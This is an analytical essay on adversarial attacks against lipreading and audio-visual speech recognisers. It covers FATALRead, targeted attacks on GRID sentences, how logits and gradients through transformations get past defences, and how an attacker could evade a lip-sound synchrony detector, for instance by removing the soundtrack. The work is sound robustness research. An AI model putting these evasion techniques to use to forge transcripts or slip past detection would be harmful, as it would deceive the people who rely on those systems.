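Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu attacked a simpler kind of model that chooses a single word from a fixed list. Assael and colleagues noted in 2016 that earlier end-to-end lipreading models only classified words in this way. Word classifiers have remained a separate line of research and are usually tested on the LRW dataset.

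The three researchers experimented on LRW and said that, to their knowledge, they were the first to fool lipreading models on word recognition. Earlier work does not contradict this claim, since the LipNet paper concerned sentences and Ma and colleagues' 2019 attack on LRW altered sound as well as video. The researchers used other people's code and pretrained models and released their own code, so others can check the experiment more easily than they can check many attacks.

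FATALRead reports in its abstract that the attack succeeds against models that were then state of the art, succeeds more often when the loss uses logits instead of probabilities, and gets past well-known defences that transform the input. The abstract gives no success rates and doesn't specify whether the attackers chose the wrong word in advance. "Fooling" a classifier usually means making it wrong in any way, so it is safer to read FATALRead as showing a loss of accuracy, not control over the output.

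A success rate alone wouldn't show whether an attacker can choose the output, because researchers use the term both for causing any error and for producing the chosen output. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), defines the success rate of an adversarial attack in words as the proportion of incorrect predictions, but the formula directly below counts only predictions that equal the target. The two rates could differ greatly on a classifier with 500 words. If an attack made the output wrong on 95 of 100 clips but produced the chosen word on only 10, its success rate would be 95% under the written definition and 10% under the formula.

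Errors on clean clips complicate the count further. *InfoSyncNet* (2025) has an accuracy of 92.0% on LRW, which its developers describe as a new state of the art, so it gets 8% of the clips wrong without interference. On LRW-1000, a harder corpus of Mandarin words, its accuracy is 60.7%, so it would be wrong on almost 40% of clips even if an attack changed nothing. Experimenters can exclude these errors by counting only clips that the model classified correctly before the attack. If an attack lowered accuracy on LRW from 92.0% to 9.2%, it would have succeeded on 90% of the clips originally classified correctly.

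### Why logits help

The way softmax behaves when a classifier is confident plausibly explains the finding about logits. Suppose the true word has a logit of 15 and the other 499 words each have a logit of 0. Softmax then gives the true word a probability of 0.99985 and each other word about 0.0000003. The attacker needs to know how much a small change in a logit would change the objective.

| What the attacker tries to change | Logit that moves | Size of the gradient |
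|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true word | True word | 0.00015 |
| Logarithm of that probability | True word | 0.00015 |
| Probability of a chosen wrong word | Wrong word | 0.0000003 |
| Logarithm of that probability | Wrong word | almost 1 |
| Gap between the two logits | Either | 1 |

When the model is nearly certain, changing a logit hardly affects the probabilities, so the gradients almost disappear just when the attacker has the largest gap to close. If the true word's logit leads by 24 instead of 15, single-precision arithmetic rounds the word's probability to exactly 1, and its gradient becomes zero. The gradient of the gap between two logits, with respect to each logit, stays the same size throughout the attack.

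This problem affects an untargeted attack that raises the usual training loss, as the second row of the table shows. It doesn't affect a targeted attack that lowers the usual loss on the chosen word, because the logarithm restores the gradient. The sign methods are also less sensitive, since the sign of each pixel's gradient stays the same until rounding changes it. An attack that also penalises the size of the perturbation is badly affected, because the penalty outweighs a gradient of 0.00015 and the optimiser leaves the clip nearly unchanged.

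Logits don't give the attacker any information that exact probabilities lack, because the gap between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Using logits improves the search by changing the shape of the objective and increasing numerical precision, but it doesn't make the classifier itself more vulnerable. An experiment that used the flat objective could therefore make a lipreading model look more robust than it is.

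### The mouth is small, but the clip is long

Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu argue that lipreading models are harder to attack than image classifiers because they use information spread over time, and harder than other video classifiers because the region that matters is smaller. The second point is correct for a single frame. LipNet's mouth crop has 5,000 pixels, about 5% as many as a full GRID frame, and changes outside the crop don't affect the network's input as long as the face detector still finds the mouth in the same place.

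A whole LipNet clip has 1,125,000 pixel values, about four times the 268,203 in a 299 × 299 colour photograph, a common input size for image classifiers. This gives the attacker more places to make small changes. An LRW clip is shorter but still has far more pixel values than a single crop.

The attack could also be harder because the network combines neighbouring frames, so a change that helps in one frame may have a different effect once it is combined with the others. This is a reason to take repeated steps, but backpropagation still covers all the frames together. The three researchers therefore describe a real difficulty for an attacker who applies an image attack to each frame separately, but it is much smaller for one who differentiates through the whole lipreading model.

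### Defences that transform the clip

A transformation-based defence alters every input before the model processes it, to try to destroy the perturbation while leaving the speech readable. Examples include JPEG compression, smoothing, and reducing the number of brightness levels. FATALRead's success against such defences may seem surprising, because the perturbation is faint and the transformation can be coarse.

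Making the video coarser isn't enough to remove an attacker's changes. Suppose a defence merges the 256 brightness levels into 32 bands, each 8 levels wide, and the attacker adds 4 to a pixel. A pixel at 98 moves to 102, which is in the same band (96 to 103), so the defence removes the change. A pixel at 100 moves to 104, which is in the next band, so the defence turns the change of 4 into a change of 8. If pixels are spread evenly over the levels, half of the changes vanish and the other half double, so the average change is still 4.

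Rounding disturbs a single pixel a lot, but the attack relies on the sum over many pixels. If all the gradients in a clip of LipNet's size were equally large, rounding would typically change the perturbation's summed effect by only about a tenth of 1%. The defence will do somewhat better in practice, because real gradients are unequal, real networks aren't linear, and rounding also disturbs the clean clip. It still targets the wrong quantity, because it removes the precision of individual pixels but leaves their average direction in place.

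Smoothing is a more serious obstacle. If the attacker raises one pixel by 4 and lowers its neighbour by 4, averaging the two removes both changes. Smoothing would therefore remove most of a perturbation made of such fine patterns, but not one made of broader patches. JPEG compression has a partly similar effect because it discards fine detail first.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can treat it as the first layer of the network and compute gradients through it. The resulting perturbation will contain only patterns that survive the smoothing. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker applies it when computing the output and ignores it when computing the gradients. It is unclear from the abstract whether FATALRead got past the defences by preparing for them. Success without preparation would be more worrying, because the attacker wouldn't need to know the operator's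 choice of transformation in advance.

Its scope is limited in either case. An untargeted attack gets past a defence if the output is still wrong after the transformation, which may itself help by damaging the speech, whereas a forged sentence would have to come out with every letter unchanged.

### Why a sentence is harder to force than a word

Choosing one of 500 equally available words takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of information. Choosing one of the 64,000 GRID sentences takes about 16 bits. Choosing any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 133 bits, although many of those combinations would make no sense and it would be hard to get a model to output them.

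The number of bits measures how much the attacker gets to decide, which is not quite the same as how hard the model is to attack. GRID is easier than LRW in one respect, because its grammar offers far fewer choices for each word. The difficulty is that one perturbation has to force all six words. If an attack forced each word 90% of the time and failures were independent, it would force all six only 53% of the time. To get 90% of sentences exactly right, it would have to force each word more than 98% of the time.

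Targeted attacks also have to meet more conditions on the network's output. An untargeted attack on an LRW classifier succeeds if any of the 499 wrong words outscores the right one, whereas forcing a chosen word requires that word to outscore all 499 others. To force a fixed labelling of LipNet's 75 frames under greedy decoding, the chosen symbol has to outscore 27 others in every frame, which makes 2,025 conditions. CTC accepts many labellings for the same sentence, but one stray letter in one frame can still make the transcript wrong.

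The same pixels can also affect several words in a sentence. A pixel change that makes "red" more probable may make "zero" less probable, in which case the attacker has to compromise. An LRW classifier predicts one word from a whole clip, while LipNet has about three frames per character, although the attacker can also change distant frames to influence a character.

A rough estimate of the perturbation budget needed to target several words at once assumes that each of k decisions depends on every pixel, with gradients that are equally large and unrelated. If the attacker takes one sign step along the sum of the k gradients, the step pushes each decision 1/√k as hard as a step aimed at that decision alone. For six words this is 41%, so the attacker would need about 2.4 times the budget to push each word as hard as a single word.

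By this estimate, doubling the length of a target from 20 to 40 characters should raise the necessary distortion by a factor of √2, or 3 dB. Carlini and Wagner measured an increase of 0.1 dB per character on sound, which would give 2 dB. This rough agreement may be partly luck, as they used a different optimiser and a different kind of input, but both figures suggest that the necessary distortion rises gradually as the text gets longer. Therefore, neither FATALRead's success on single words nor the extra difficulty of sentences settles whether an attacker can make a model output a chosen sentence from silent video.

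### Since 2022

There appears to be no published replication of either attack, and no later attack that uses silent video alone, whether on a CTC model or on a word classifier. The evidence for this is weak. A table in Wen and colleagues' June 2025 survey lists 25 adversarial attacks on models that process sound, video or both. Sixteen are on speech recognition from sound, two are on language models that interpret video, one is on audio-visual models, and none is on lipreading. But the table also omits the LipNet attack and FATALRead, both published years earlier, so a newer attack could easily be missing too.

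The models have changed in the meantime. *InfoSyncNet* trains its model to cope with variations in lighting and in the direction the speaker faces. These changes occur naturally, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so better accuracy on varied clips is a poor guide to how the model would respond to an attack. The model also has a quantisation module between its encoder and decoder. Rounding values can block gradients and make a simple attack fail, but training a network as a whole requires a way to pass gradients through every part of it, and an attacker who has the model can use the same method.

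FATALRead's code is public and *InfoSyncNet* links to a code repository, so a direct test would be fairly easy. The experimenter would choose a random target word for each clip, fix the perturbation budget in pixel values, and count how often the classifier outputs that word. A test on a word classifier can't measure control over whole transcripts, but repeating the attack on LipNet would, with random GRID sentences as targets and only exact matches after beam search counted as successes.

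## What do attacks on models that see and hear show about exact control?

Detailed figures on forcing exact sentences exist for audio-visual speech recognisers, a closely related kind of model that transcribes speech from video and sound together. Ma, Petridis and Pantic attacked one in a paper they posted in December 2019 and revised in February 2021. They mainly wanted to detect attacks, but testing a detector requires many altered clips, so they also recorded how often their attack produced the target sentence.

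### Ten target sentences

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Ma and colleagues used a white-box attack on a model that transcribes GRID sentences. The attack altered the audio and video at once, with a separate L-infinity budget for each. They chose ten target sentences, made 300 adversarial examples for each, and ran the attack for 800 iterations. On the paper's demonstration page, the model transcribes one group of altered clips as "lay red at C eight soon", and the target for another group is "bin blue at A zero please". Both are valid GRID sentences, so in these examples the attacker is choosing among the kind of sentences the model normally transcribes.

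The video budgets were 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The audio budgets were 256, 512 and 1,024, presumably on the 16-bit scale, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. The largest audio budget would then be 1/32 of the maximum, or −30 dB. That is close to Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB for sound alone, but they measured against the loudest sample in each recording. Speech rarely reaches the format's maximum, so the changes at the largest budget were probably louder relative to the speech than theirs.

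| Video budget | Audio budget | Partially targeted success | Fully targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 100% | 77% |
| 8 | 512 | 94% | 36% |
| 8 | 256 | 67% | 8% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 512 | 78% | 19% |
| 4 | 256 | 42% | 2% |

The attacker got the exact sentence about three times in four with the largest budgets and one time in fifty with the smallest. The iterated attack on single words from LRW left the word model with an accuracy of 0.07% at its smallest budgets. The two experiments used different models and corpora, but changes of a size that made the word model almost always wrong hardly ever made the other model output a chosen sentence.

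Some targets were much easier than others. At the largest audio budget, the rate of exact matches ranged from 62% to 91% across the ten sentences. That spread is too wide to be due to chance, because if every target had a true success rate of 77%, the rate in a sample of 300 clips would usually fall within five percentage points of it. An attacker who can choose between several useful sentences could therefore do better than average, while one who needs a particular sentence might do worse.

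The success rates are low at small budgets, but suitable perturbations may exist that the attack didn't find in 800 iterations. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000. A better search could raise every figure in the table, though nobody seems to have published one for this model.

It is also safest to compare these attacks with others by their budgets, because Ma and colleagues report pixel distortion on different scales in different tables. For example, they give the single-step attack on words an L2 distortion of 0.87 at a video budget of 4. That figure can't be on the 0-to-255 scale, because changing one pixel by 4 gives an L2 norm of 4. Comparing it with a distortion from another table could make one attack seem far fainter than the other when only the units differ.

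### What a partial success is worth

The partially targeted rates look impressive until one asks how often an attack would reach the threshold by accident. Two random GRID sentences agree on the command with a probability of 1/4, and likewise on the colour, the preposition and the adverb. They agree on the letter with a probability of 1/25 and on the digit with a probability of 1/10. The average number of shared words is therefore

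4 × 1/4 + 1/25 + 1/10 = 1.14

The four words that have four options each produce zero, one, two, three or four matches with probabilities of 31.6%, 42.2%, 21.1%, 4.7% and 0.4%. The letter and the digit together produce zero, one or two matches with probabilities of 86.4%, 13.2% and 0.4%. Combining these two distributions gives the probability of each number of matches in the whole sentence. For instance, three matches can come from three four-option words alone, from two of them plus either the letter or the digit, or from one of them plus both the letter and the digit.

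| Words shared by two random GRID sentences | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% |
| 1 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 23.9% |
| 3 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.07% |
| 6 | 0.0016% |

The chance baseline therefore depends heavily on which wording of Ma and colleagues' threshold is correct. It is 8.1% for a WER of "up to 50%" and 1.1% for "less than 50%". Their demonstration page also uses "up to", so the more lenient threshold is more likely.

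This matters most for the smallest budgets. Suppose some attacks steer the model's output close to the target, and the rest produce an unrelated GRID sentence. With a baseline of 8.1%, about 37% of the attacks would have to steer the output to give a total partial success rate of 42%. So most of the partial successes are real, even at these budgets. A rate of 10% would have shown almost nothing, because it is so close to the baseline.

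Chance explains almost none of the exact matches. If the 2% exact-match rate at the smallest budgets covers all 3,000 examples, the attack produced about 60 exact sentences. Random guessing would produce even one in only about 1 of every 21 experiments of that size. The attack clearly has some control over the whole sentence, even when it usually fails.

A partial success may still be useless to an attacker. If the target is "lay red at C eight soon", the output "lay blue at G eight now" has three correct words and would count under the lenient wording, although the colour and the letter are wrong. The output "lay red at B four soon" has four correct words and would count under either wording, but it gets the letter and the digit wrong, and those carry about 8 of the 16 bits of information in a GRID sentence.

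The gap between the two success rates also suggests how the attack fails. At a video budget of 8 and an audio budget of 512, the attack succeeded partially in 94% of cases and fully in 36%. If every word were equally and independently likely to be right, a partial rate of 94% would imply a chance of about 72% per word. All six words would then be right only 14% of the time, less than half the measured rate. Assuming that both rates describe comparable runs, the failures seem to be concentrated in certain clips or targets, while the attack succeeds fully on others. Averaging over all clips hides this variation, which would benefit an attacker who could choose the footage.

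### How much of the work the sound does

Doubling the audio budget raised the exact match rate more than doubling the video budget did. At a video budget of 4 and an audio budget of 512, the rate was 19%. Doubling the video budget raised it to 36%, while doubling the audio budget raised it to 66%. At the smallest pair of budgets, the rate was 2%, and the same changes raised it to 8% and 19%. Cutting the audio budget from 1,024 to 256 lowered the rate from 77% to 8% at a video budget of 8, and from 66% to 2% at a video budget of 4. The partially targeted attacks followed the same pattern.

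The video perturbation also contributed, since a larger video budget improved the result at every audio budget. The two budgets are on unrelated scales, so doubling one isn't necessarily equivalent to doubling the other. Sound probably has the advantage because this model's output depends more on audio than on video. The number of values the attacker can change doesn't explain it. Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate in speech recognition, contain 48,000 values, whereas a LipNet clip has more than a million.

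That would not be surprising for GRID, since the speakers recorded their sentences in a booth, and a model can distinguish "B" from "P" from clean sound alone. Noise makes the picture more useful, but Lin and Harte (2024, *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*) consider it unclear how much the picture contributes even in recent systems, and whether these systems fully use the cues it offers.

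The balance between audio and video can reverse in other tasks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, trained a model to classify events in the Kinetics-Sounds dataset and then hid random parts of each clip. Hiding part of the video reduced accuracy by 12.3% more than hiding the same proportion of the sound. How much an attacker can achieve by changing pixels therefore depends on how much the model uses them, and the table for GRID can't be used to convert between audio and video budgets in general.

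### The missing test with clean sound

Ma and colleagues report no results with an audio budget of zero. Later researchers attacked each stream separately, but for other tasks. *Push-Pull* (2022) covers audio-only, visual-only and joint attacks on active speaker detection, where a model decides whether a visible person is the one talking. Its visual-only attack sets the audio budget to zero, and its joint attack optimises both perturbations together. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) compares attacks on sound, picture and both for a model that recognises events. Neither task involves a transcript, so neither experiment shows how far a visual-only attack can control one.

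The exact match rate in the table falls from 66% to 19% to 2% as the audio budget shrinks, so for this model it would presumably be close to zero if the sound were not changed at all. That guess is not a good basis for estimating the rate on silent video, because clean sound gives an audio-visual model evidence for the words the speaker really said. The altered pixels have to overcome that evidence, which a lipreading model does not receive.

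An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model adds separate scores from the sound and the picture. At one position in the sentence, the true word scores 9 points higher than the target word on sound and 3 points higher on picture. Within the attack budgets, the attacker can shift the sound gap by up to 10 points and the picture gap by up to 4.

| Situation | Lead of the true word | Largest shift the attacker can make | Result |
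|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual model, both streams altered | 12 | 14 | Target word wins |
| Audio-visual model, only the picture altered | 12 | 4 | True word wins |
| Model that uses only the picture | 3 | 4 | Target word wins |

The same pixel changes fail in the second row and succeed in the third, so a poor result for a video-only attack on an audio-visual model would be little evidence about lipreading. A good result would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that pixel changes could force a sentence even when clear audio contradicts it.

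Real models don't separate the scores so neatly. A network that trains without sound also has to learn more from the lips, which could make an attack harder by giving the true word a lead of more than 3 points, or easier by making each pixel more influential. Ma and colleagues' 77% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for an attack on silent video. It does show that an attacker who can alter the sound as well as the video can often control all six words of a GRID sentence.

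### Checking the lips against the sound

Ma and colleagues based their detector on the idea that an attack disturbs the normal relationship between lips and sound. When a speaker closes the lips for the "b" in "blue", the sound has a matching gap and burst. The detector measures how well the lip movements and sound fit together and flags clips with a low score. It doesn't use the transcript or look for suspicious pixels.

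In the usual design, a synchrony network converts a short stretch of video into one list of numbers and a short stretch of sound into another. Its developers train it so that the two lists are close when the stretches belong to the same moment and far apart when they don't. To score a clip, a program shifts the sound earlier and later relative to the picture and measures the distance between the lists at each shift. A genuine clip should have a clear minimum at the correct alignment. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest one. For example, if the median is 12 and the minimum is 6, the score is 6, and an attack that raises only the minimum, to 9, lowers the score to 3.

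Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for this approach. They compared four attack methods on their event classifier and found that the methods better at fooling other models left the classifier's internal features for sound and picture less similar. Four methods are a small sample, and an event classifier is not a synchrony network, but the result is consistent with what Ma and colleagues expected.

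Ma and colleagues evaluated the detector using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen altered clip gets a lower synchrony score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. On GRID sentences, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 for partially targeted attacks and 0.83 to 0.90 for fully targeted ones.

For exact sentences, the lower synchrony scores suggest that the perturbations don't imitate the speech of the target sentence in any way that another network recognises. If they did, the lips and the sound should agree on the new sentence, since both perturbations aim at the same target, and a synchrony network should find the altered clip about as well matched as a real one. The perturbations seem to exploit the particular recogniser the attacker computed them for.

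A detector with an AUC of 0.90 would still make many errors. Suppose the scores of clean and altered clips both follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean clips. It would then catch about 57% of altered clips with an AUC of 0.90, and about 23% with an AUC of 0.74. If 10 clips in a batch of 10,000 were altered, even the better detector would raise about 500 false alarms to find five or six of them. The score could still help someone decide which clips to examine, especially if a person can check them by listening.

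### Attacking the detector too

In that evaluation, Ma and colleagues applied existing attacks, which target the speech recogniser but not a synchrony check. An attacker who knows about the check can optimise against it too, since the detector is also a neural network with gradients. Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021) did this in *DARE*, attacking an audio-visual word-recognition model and a detection network together.

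One general way to do this is to minimise

L(f(x + δ), t) − λ · S(x + δ)

where x and δ now cover both the sound and the picture, S is the synchrony score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about it. The first term pushes the recogniser towards the target, and the second rewards changes that keep the streams apparently synchronised. In an untargeted attack, the attacker would replace the first term with one that makes the true word less probable. Calculating the minimum and the median distance doesn't block the gradients, because each can pass a gradient back to the distance it selects.

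The attacker needs the detector's weights, or a good substitute for them, and has to satisfy one more condition within the same budget. A rough estimate suggests that this condition would add little to the budget needed. If a sentence involves six equally demanding and unrelated decisions, and evading the detector counts as a seventh, the necessary budget grows by a factor of √7/√6, or about 8%. The increase could be considerably larger if the changes that force a sentence also disturb the synchrony, as the detector assumes.

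DARE undermines synchrony as a defence against an informed attacker, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can force an exact sentence and still pass the synchrony check, because a word model makes only one decision per clip. Testing this would require repeating the joint attack on Ma and colleagues' GRID model and counting only attacks that produce all six target words and pass the detector. The result would show how far the 77% falls when the attacker has to fool both networks.

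By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' misalignment attack deliberately reduces the similarity between the sound and picture features, because they expected this to make the altered clip more effective against models the attacker can't inspect. A synchrony check would probably detect this attack more easily. An attacker facing an unknown recogniser protected by such a check may therefore have to balance fooling the recogniser against avoiding detection, although no one appears to have tested that combination on speech.

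Little work on transcripts has followed. The table in the 2025 survey by Wen and colleagues lists no attacks on audio-visual speech recognition, but it is incomplete and omits the 2019 and 2021 attacks. *Push-Pull* and Zhang and colleagues both use untargeted objectives, so they don't test whether an attacker can choose the output.

### Why the check can't protect a silent clip

The program computes a synchrony score by shifting a clip's sound against its picture and comparing the resulting distances. It can't compute a score for a silent clip, so lowering the threshold or training a better synchrony network wouldn't help.

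The same limitation gives an attacker a simple way around the detector. If a system also accepts silent video, the attacker can remove the soundtrack before submitting the clip. The system would then rely on lipreading alone, and the synchrony check couldn't run. An operator could refuse silent clips, but people use lipreading largely because some footage has no usable sound.

If the operator can recover the original soundtrack from another source, they can run the synchrony check again. A perturbation of the pixels alone might still lower the synchrony score, although Ma and colleagues measured only clips in which both streams had changed. The operator could also listen to the soundtrack, which would expose a forged sentence far more reliably than a score with an AUC of 0.90.

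## Which transcripts can an attacker force, and which are out of reach?

Some transcripts are impossible for a particular model because its output layer can't produce them, however the pixels change. Simple counting identifies most of these. Many others are possible in principle but may need a larger perturbation than the budget allows. Finding out how hard they are to force takes experiments, and few researchers have run them on video.

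### What CTC rules out

A model trained with CTC can output only the symbols in its output layer. LipNet's are the 26 letters, the space and the blank, so no perturbation can make it output "4", an apostrophe or a question mark, and an attacker who wants the digit has to spell it as "four". Other versions of LipNet have different alphabets. Sheth's version, described in *Exploration of Visual Speech Recognition with LipNet*, has 41 outputs per frame, which leaves room for numerals or punctuation.

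The number of frames limits the length of the text. As Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains, several frames can share one character, but one frame can't produce several. Since doubled letters also need a blank between them, a text with U characters, r of which repeat the character just before them, needs at least

U + r frames.

"Place red by a one soon" has 23 characters including spaces, and one doubled letter, in "soon", so it needs at least 24 of the 75 frames in a GRID clip. The GRID sentences that need the most frames, such as "place green with B three please", have 31 characters and two doubled letters, so they need at least 33. All 64,000 sentences in the grammar therefore fit easily in a clip.

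(Hannun gives a stricter rule, in which r repeats make the longest possible text 2r − 1 characters shorter than the input. That is correct for one repeat but not for more. In *Understanding CTCLoss*, a discussion on a programming forum, the example is a text of three identical labels. Five steps are enough: label, blank, label, blank, label. Hannun's rule would require six.)

At 25 frames per second, a transcript can have at most 25 characters per second, or 75 in a three-second clip. Such a clip could fit at most three copies of "place red by a one soon" in a row, which would need 74 frames. The audio model DeepSpeech has 50 frames per second, so its limit is twice as high. A model that merges several frames into each output step can output fewer symbols, but each symbol can hold more text if the symbols are pieces of words instead of letters.

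Targets become harder to force well before they become impossible. In 75 frames, about 10²⁸ frame-by-frame labellings produce a single "place red by a one soon", so the attacker can put each letter wherever the clip makes it easiest. Only 143 labellings produce three copies of the sentence, and the model has to output one particular symbol at almost every frame. On audio, Carlini and Wagner forced transcripts as long as DeepSpeech can output for a clip, but the largest change to the sound was ten times as big as the one needed for ordinary sentences with the same kind of loss.

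An impossible target has zero probability and therefore an infinite CTC loss. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has an option that replaces infinite losses with zero, which can mislead an attacker by making an impossible target appear to have a perfect score from the start. Softmax gives every symbol some probability in every frame, so a finite loss shows only that the text fits in the available frames, not that any perturbation within the budget would produce it.

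### How the decoder can change the result

LipNet's beam search doesn't simply look for the text with the lowest CTC loss, because it also uses a language model. According to Hannun, the usual method is to look for the text Y with the highest value of

P(Y | x) · P_LM(Y)^α · L(Y)^β

Here P(Y | x) is the CTC probability, P_LM(Y) is the probability the language model gives the text, and L(Y) is the text's length. The exponent α sets how much the language model counts. Each extra character lowers P_LM(Y), and the length term compensates for this. Assael and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 1.5, and their language model predicts each character from the previous four.

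Taking logarithms shows what the attacker has to achieve. The target t beats a rival text o only if

ln P(t | x) − ln P(o | x) > α[ln P_LM(o) − ln P_LM(t)] + β[ln L(o) − ln L(t)]

The CTC loss covers only the first term. Suppose the speaker says "place blue by A one soon" and the attacker wants "place gold by A one soon". The attack raises the CTC probability of the target to 0.6 and leaves the original at 0.1. If the language model gives "gold" a thousandth of the probability it gives "blue" in this position, the original still scores more than 160 times higher. The two texts are equally long, so the length term makes no difference.

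The target's CTC loss in this example is only 0.51. To guarantee that the target beats a text the language model favors a thousandfold, the loss would have to fall to about 0.001, where all other texts together have a probability of 0.1%. An attack on a decoder with a language model therefore needs some of the extra certainty that Carlini and Wagner's refined loss avoids.

The decoder can also discard the target partway through its search. LipNet's decoder keeps 200 partial texts at each step, and if it drops "place go", it can't output the complete sentence, even if that sentence would have had the highest final score. The attacker therefore has to run the real decoder on the altered clip and continue the attack if the output isn't the target.

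For targets within the GRID grammar, the language model may hardly matter. A language model trained on GRID transcripts would give all GRID sentences roughly equal probability, though Assael and colleagues don't say which text they used. On clean clips of familiar speakers, removing the language model raised LipNet's character error rate only from 1.9% to 2.0% and its word error rate from 4.8% to 5.6%. But those clips contain only GRID sentences, so the small effect is weak evidence about a target like "gold".

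Some decoders go further and make certain words impossible. Chen's *ASR Inference with CTC Decoder* describes a beam search for speech recognition that can output only words from a fixed list. If that list were GRID's 51 words, no attack could produce "gold". The attacker could still combine the 51 words in any order, with repeats, which allows about 18 billion six-word transcripts.

### Does the target have to follow GRID's grammar?

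Even without a language model in the decoder, LipNet may be easier to push towards GRID sentences, because it was trained only on them. Specifying a GRID sentence takes about 16 bits, while specifying an arbitrary string of 23 letters and spaces takes about 109. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but ordinary English sentences are also unfamiliar to LipNet. For example, the letters J, K, M and Q don't appear in any of GRID's commands, colours, prepositions, digits or adverbs, so LipNet learned to write them only alone, as letter names. An attacker who wants "make" needs both an M and a K inside a word.

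In theory, the grammar may not matter much. CTC treats the symbols in different frames as independent given the clip, so it has no rule that a digit must follow a letter. Hannun writes that speech recognisers trained with CTC learn a language model far less well than models in which each output depends on the previous ones.

The layers before the output can still learn such rules, since LipNet's recurrent layers process the whole clip before assigning any probabilities. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, found signs of this in an audio-only model. They trained it on the LibriSpeech corpus and tested it on TED talks, adding a separate language model for the talks. The recogniser had learned from LibriSpeech which text was likely, and this could skew its transcripts of the talks, so they estimated these learned probabilities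 and divided them out of the score.

Dividing out the frequency of each word piece reduced the WER on the test talks from 15.9% to 14.7%. Dividing out an estimate that also took the preceding text into account reduced it further, to 13.8%. This further gain suggests that the CTC model had learned something about which pieces follow which, not only how common each one is. However, the model was much larger than LipNet, and Yang and colleagues assumed from the start that its internal language model was fairly weak.

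*Can DNNs learn to lipread full sentences?* (2018) argues that LipNet in particular can rely heavily on GRID's predictable sentences. A different lipreading model in the paper, one with an attention decoder, still got 45.87% of visemes right with zeros in place of the video, compared with 61.52% when it received simple features of the mouth. Two visemes make up 52.56% of the transcripts in that corpus, and the paper notes that the models quickly learn to alternate between them, so the 45.87% may not reflect much knowledge of language. The result also may not apply to LipNet, because the attention decoder reads its own previous output, which LipNet's network doesn't do.

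Assael and colleagues added clips of single words to LipNet's training data, which may have weakened any bias toward whole sentences but would leave the bias toward GRID's vocabulary intact. It is also uncertain whether biases learned from clean clips still constrain the network once an attacker has altered a clip to make it behave abnormally.

No one seems to have published a direct test, which would compare grammatical and ungrammatical targets of the same length. The ten targets that Ma and colleagues used for their audio-visual model were all GRID sentences. With a video budget of 4 and an audio budget of 512, the partially targeted success rate (not the rate of exact matches) ranged from 62% for "lay green with Y seven again" to 91% for "place blue at P one again". The target with the lowest rate is also the longest of the ten, but length doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the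 shortest, "set red in X four now", reached only 76%.

Attacks on speech recognition show that a CTC model can output very odd text. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSpeech with 16 target transcripts, including "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf". They chose one clean recording from each of 109 speakers and report results on this target for 95 of them. However, DeepSpeech is built for general English, so its training text was far more varied than LipNet's.

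The number of speakers falls to 47 for a target of 123 characters, and Dar and colleagues don't explain why. The limit on length may be part of the reason, because that target has two doubled letters and so can't fit into a recording shorter than 2.5 seconds at 50 frames per second. But the limit can't explain why 14 speakers are missing for "glib jocks", since the results for a longer target, "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", include all 109. If the missing cases are failed attacks, unusual or consonant-heavy targets may be harder to force.

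### Do targets that look like the spoken words need smaller changes?

If the speaker said "place red at B one soon", then "place red at P one soon" seems like an easy target. B and P look almost the same on the lips, so a small perturbation could switch the model's output from B to P.

Few targets have this advantage. In the viseme table that Assael and colleagues used, the letter names B and P have the same viseme sequence, as do D and T, A and I, and K and Y. (K and Y match only because the table groups "w" with "k", although speakers round their lips for "w" and not for "k".) No two commands, colours, prepositions, digits or adverbs match. So for any clip, at most one of the other 63,999 GRID sentences has the same viseme sequence, and most letters have no match.

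The opposing argument is that an adversarial perturbation only has to change the network's output, which it can do without imitating lip movements, using pixel patterns that mean nothing to a human lipreader. The audio attacks support this view. Houdini worked best on target sentences that sounded similar to the original, but Carlini and Wagner could later force random ones.

Similarity could still affect the size of the perturbation. To force a sentence from classical music, Carlini and Wagner ran 20,000 iterations, four times their limit for recorded speech, and the largest change relative to the loudest sample was still about 3.5 times as big as it was for speech. Starting from speech evidently helped, but music differs from speech in many ways, and they didn't report whether targets that sounded like the original sentence needed smaller changes than others.

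In an audio study of phonetics, Dar and colleagues tested whether two speaker-recognition networks could still match each altered recording to its speaker, rather than which transcripts an attacker could force. When the target was "yes", both networks matched all 109 speakers. When it was a sentence of 108 characters, one matched only 44% of speakers and the other 72%. Dar and colleagues attribute the drop to phonetic complexity and length, but their longest targets also had dense consonant clusters and low signal-to-noise ratios, so the causes are hard to separate. They also didn't sort the results by how similar the source recording was to the target.

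A white-box attacker can look for easy targets by ranking every GRID sentence by its CTC loss on the clean clip. This takes one pass through LipNet, because a program can compute all the losses from the resulting table of probabilities. The sentences with the lowest losses are the ones the model already rates most probable. They aren't guaranteed to be the easiest to force, because the size of the pixel gradients also matters, but the ranking reflects the model's actual weaknesses rather than viseme categories drawn up by phoneticians.

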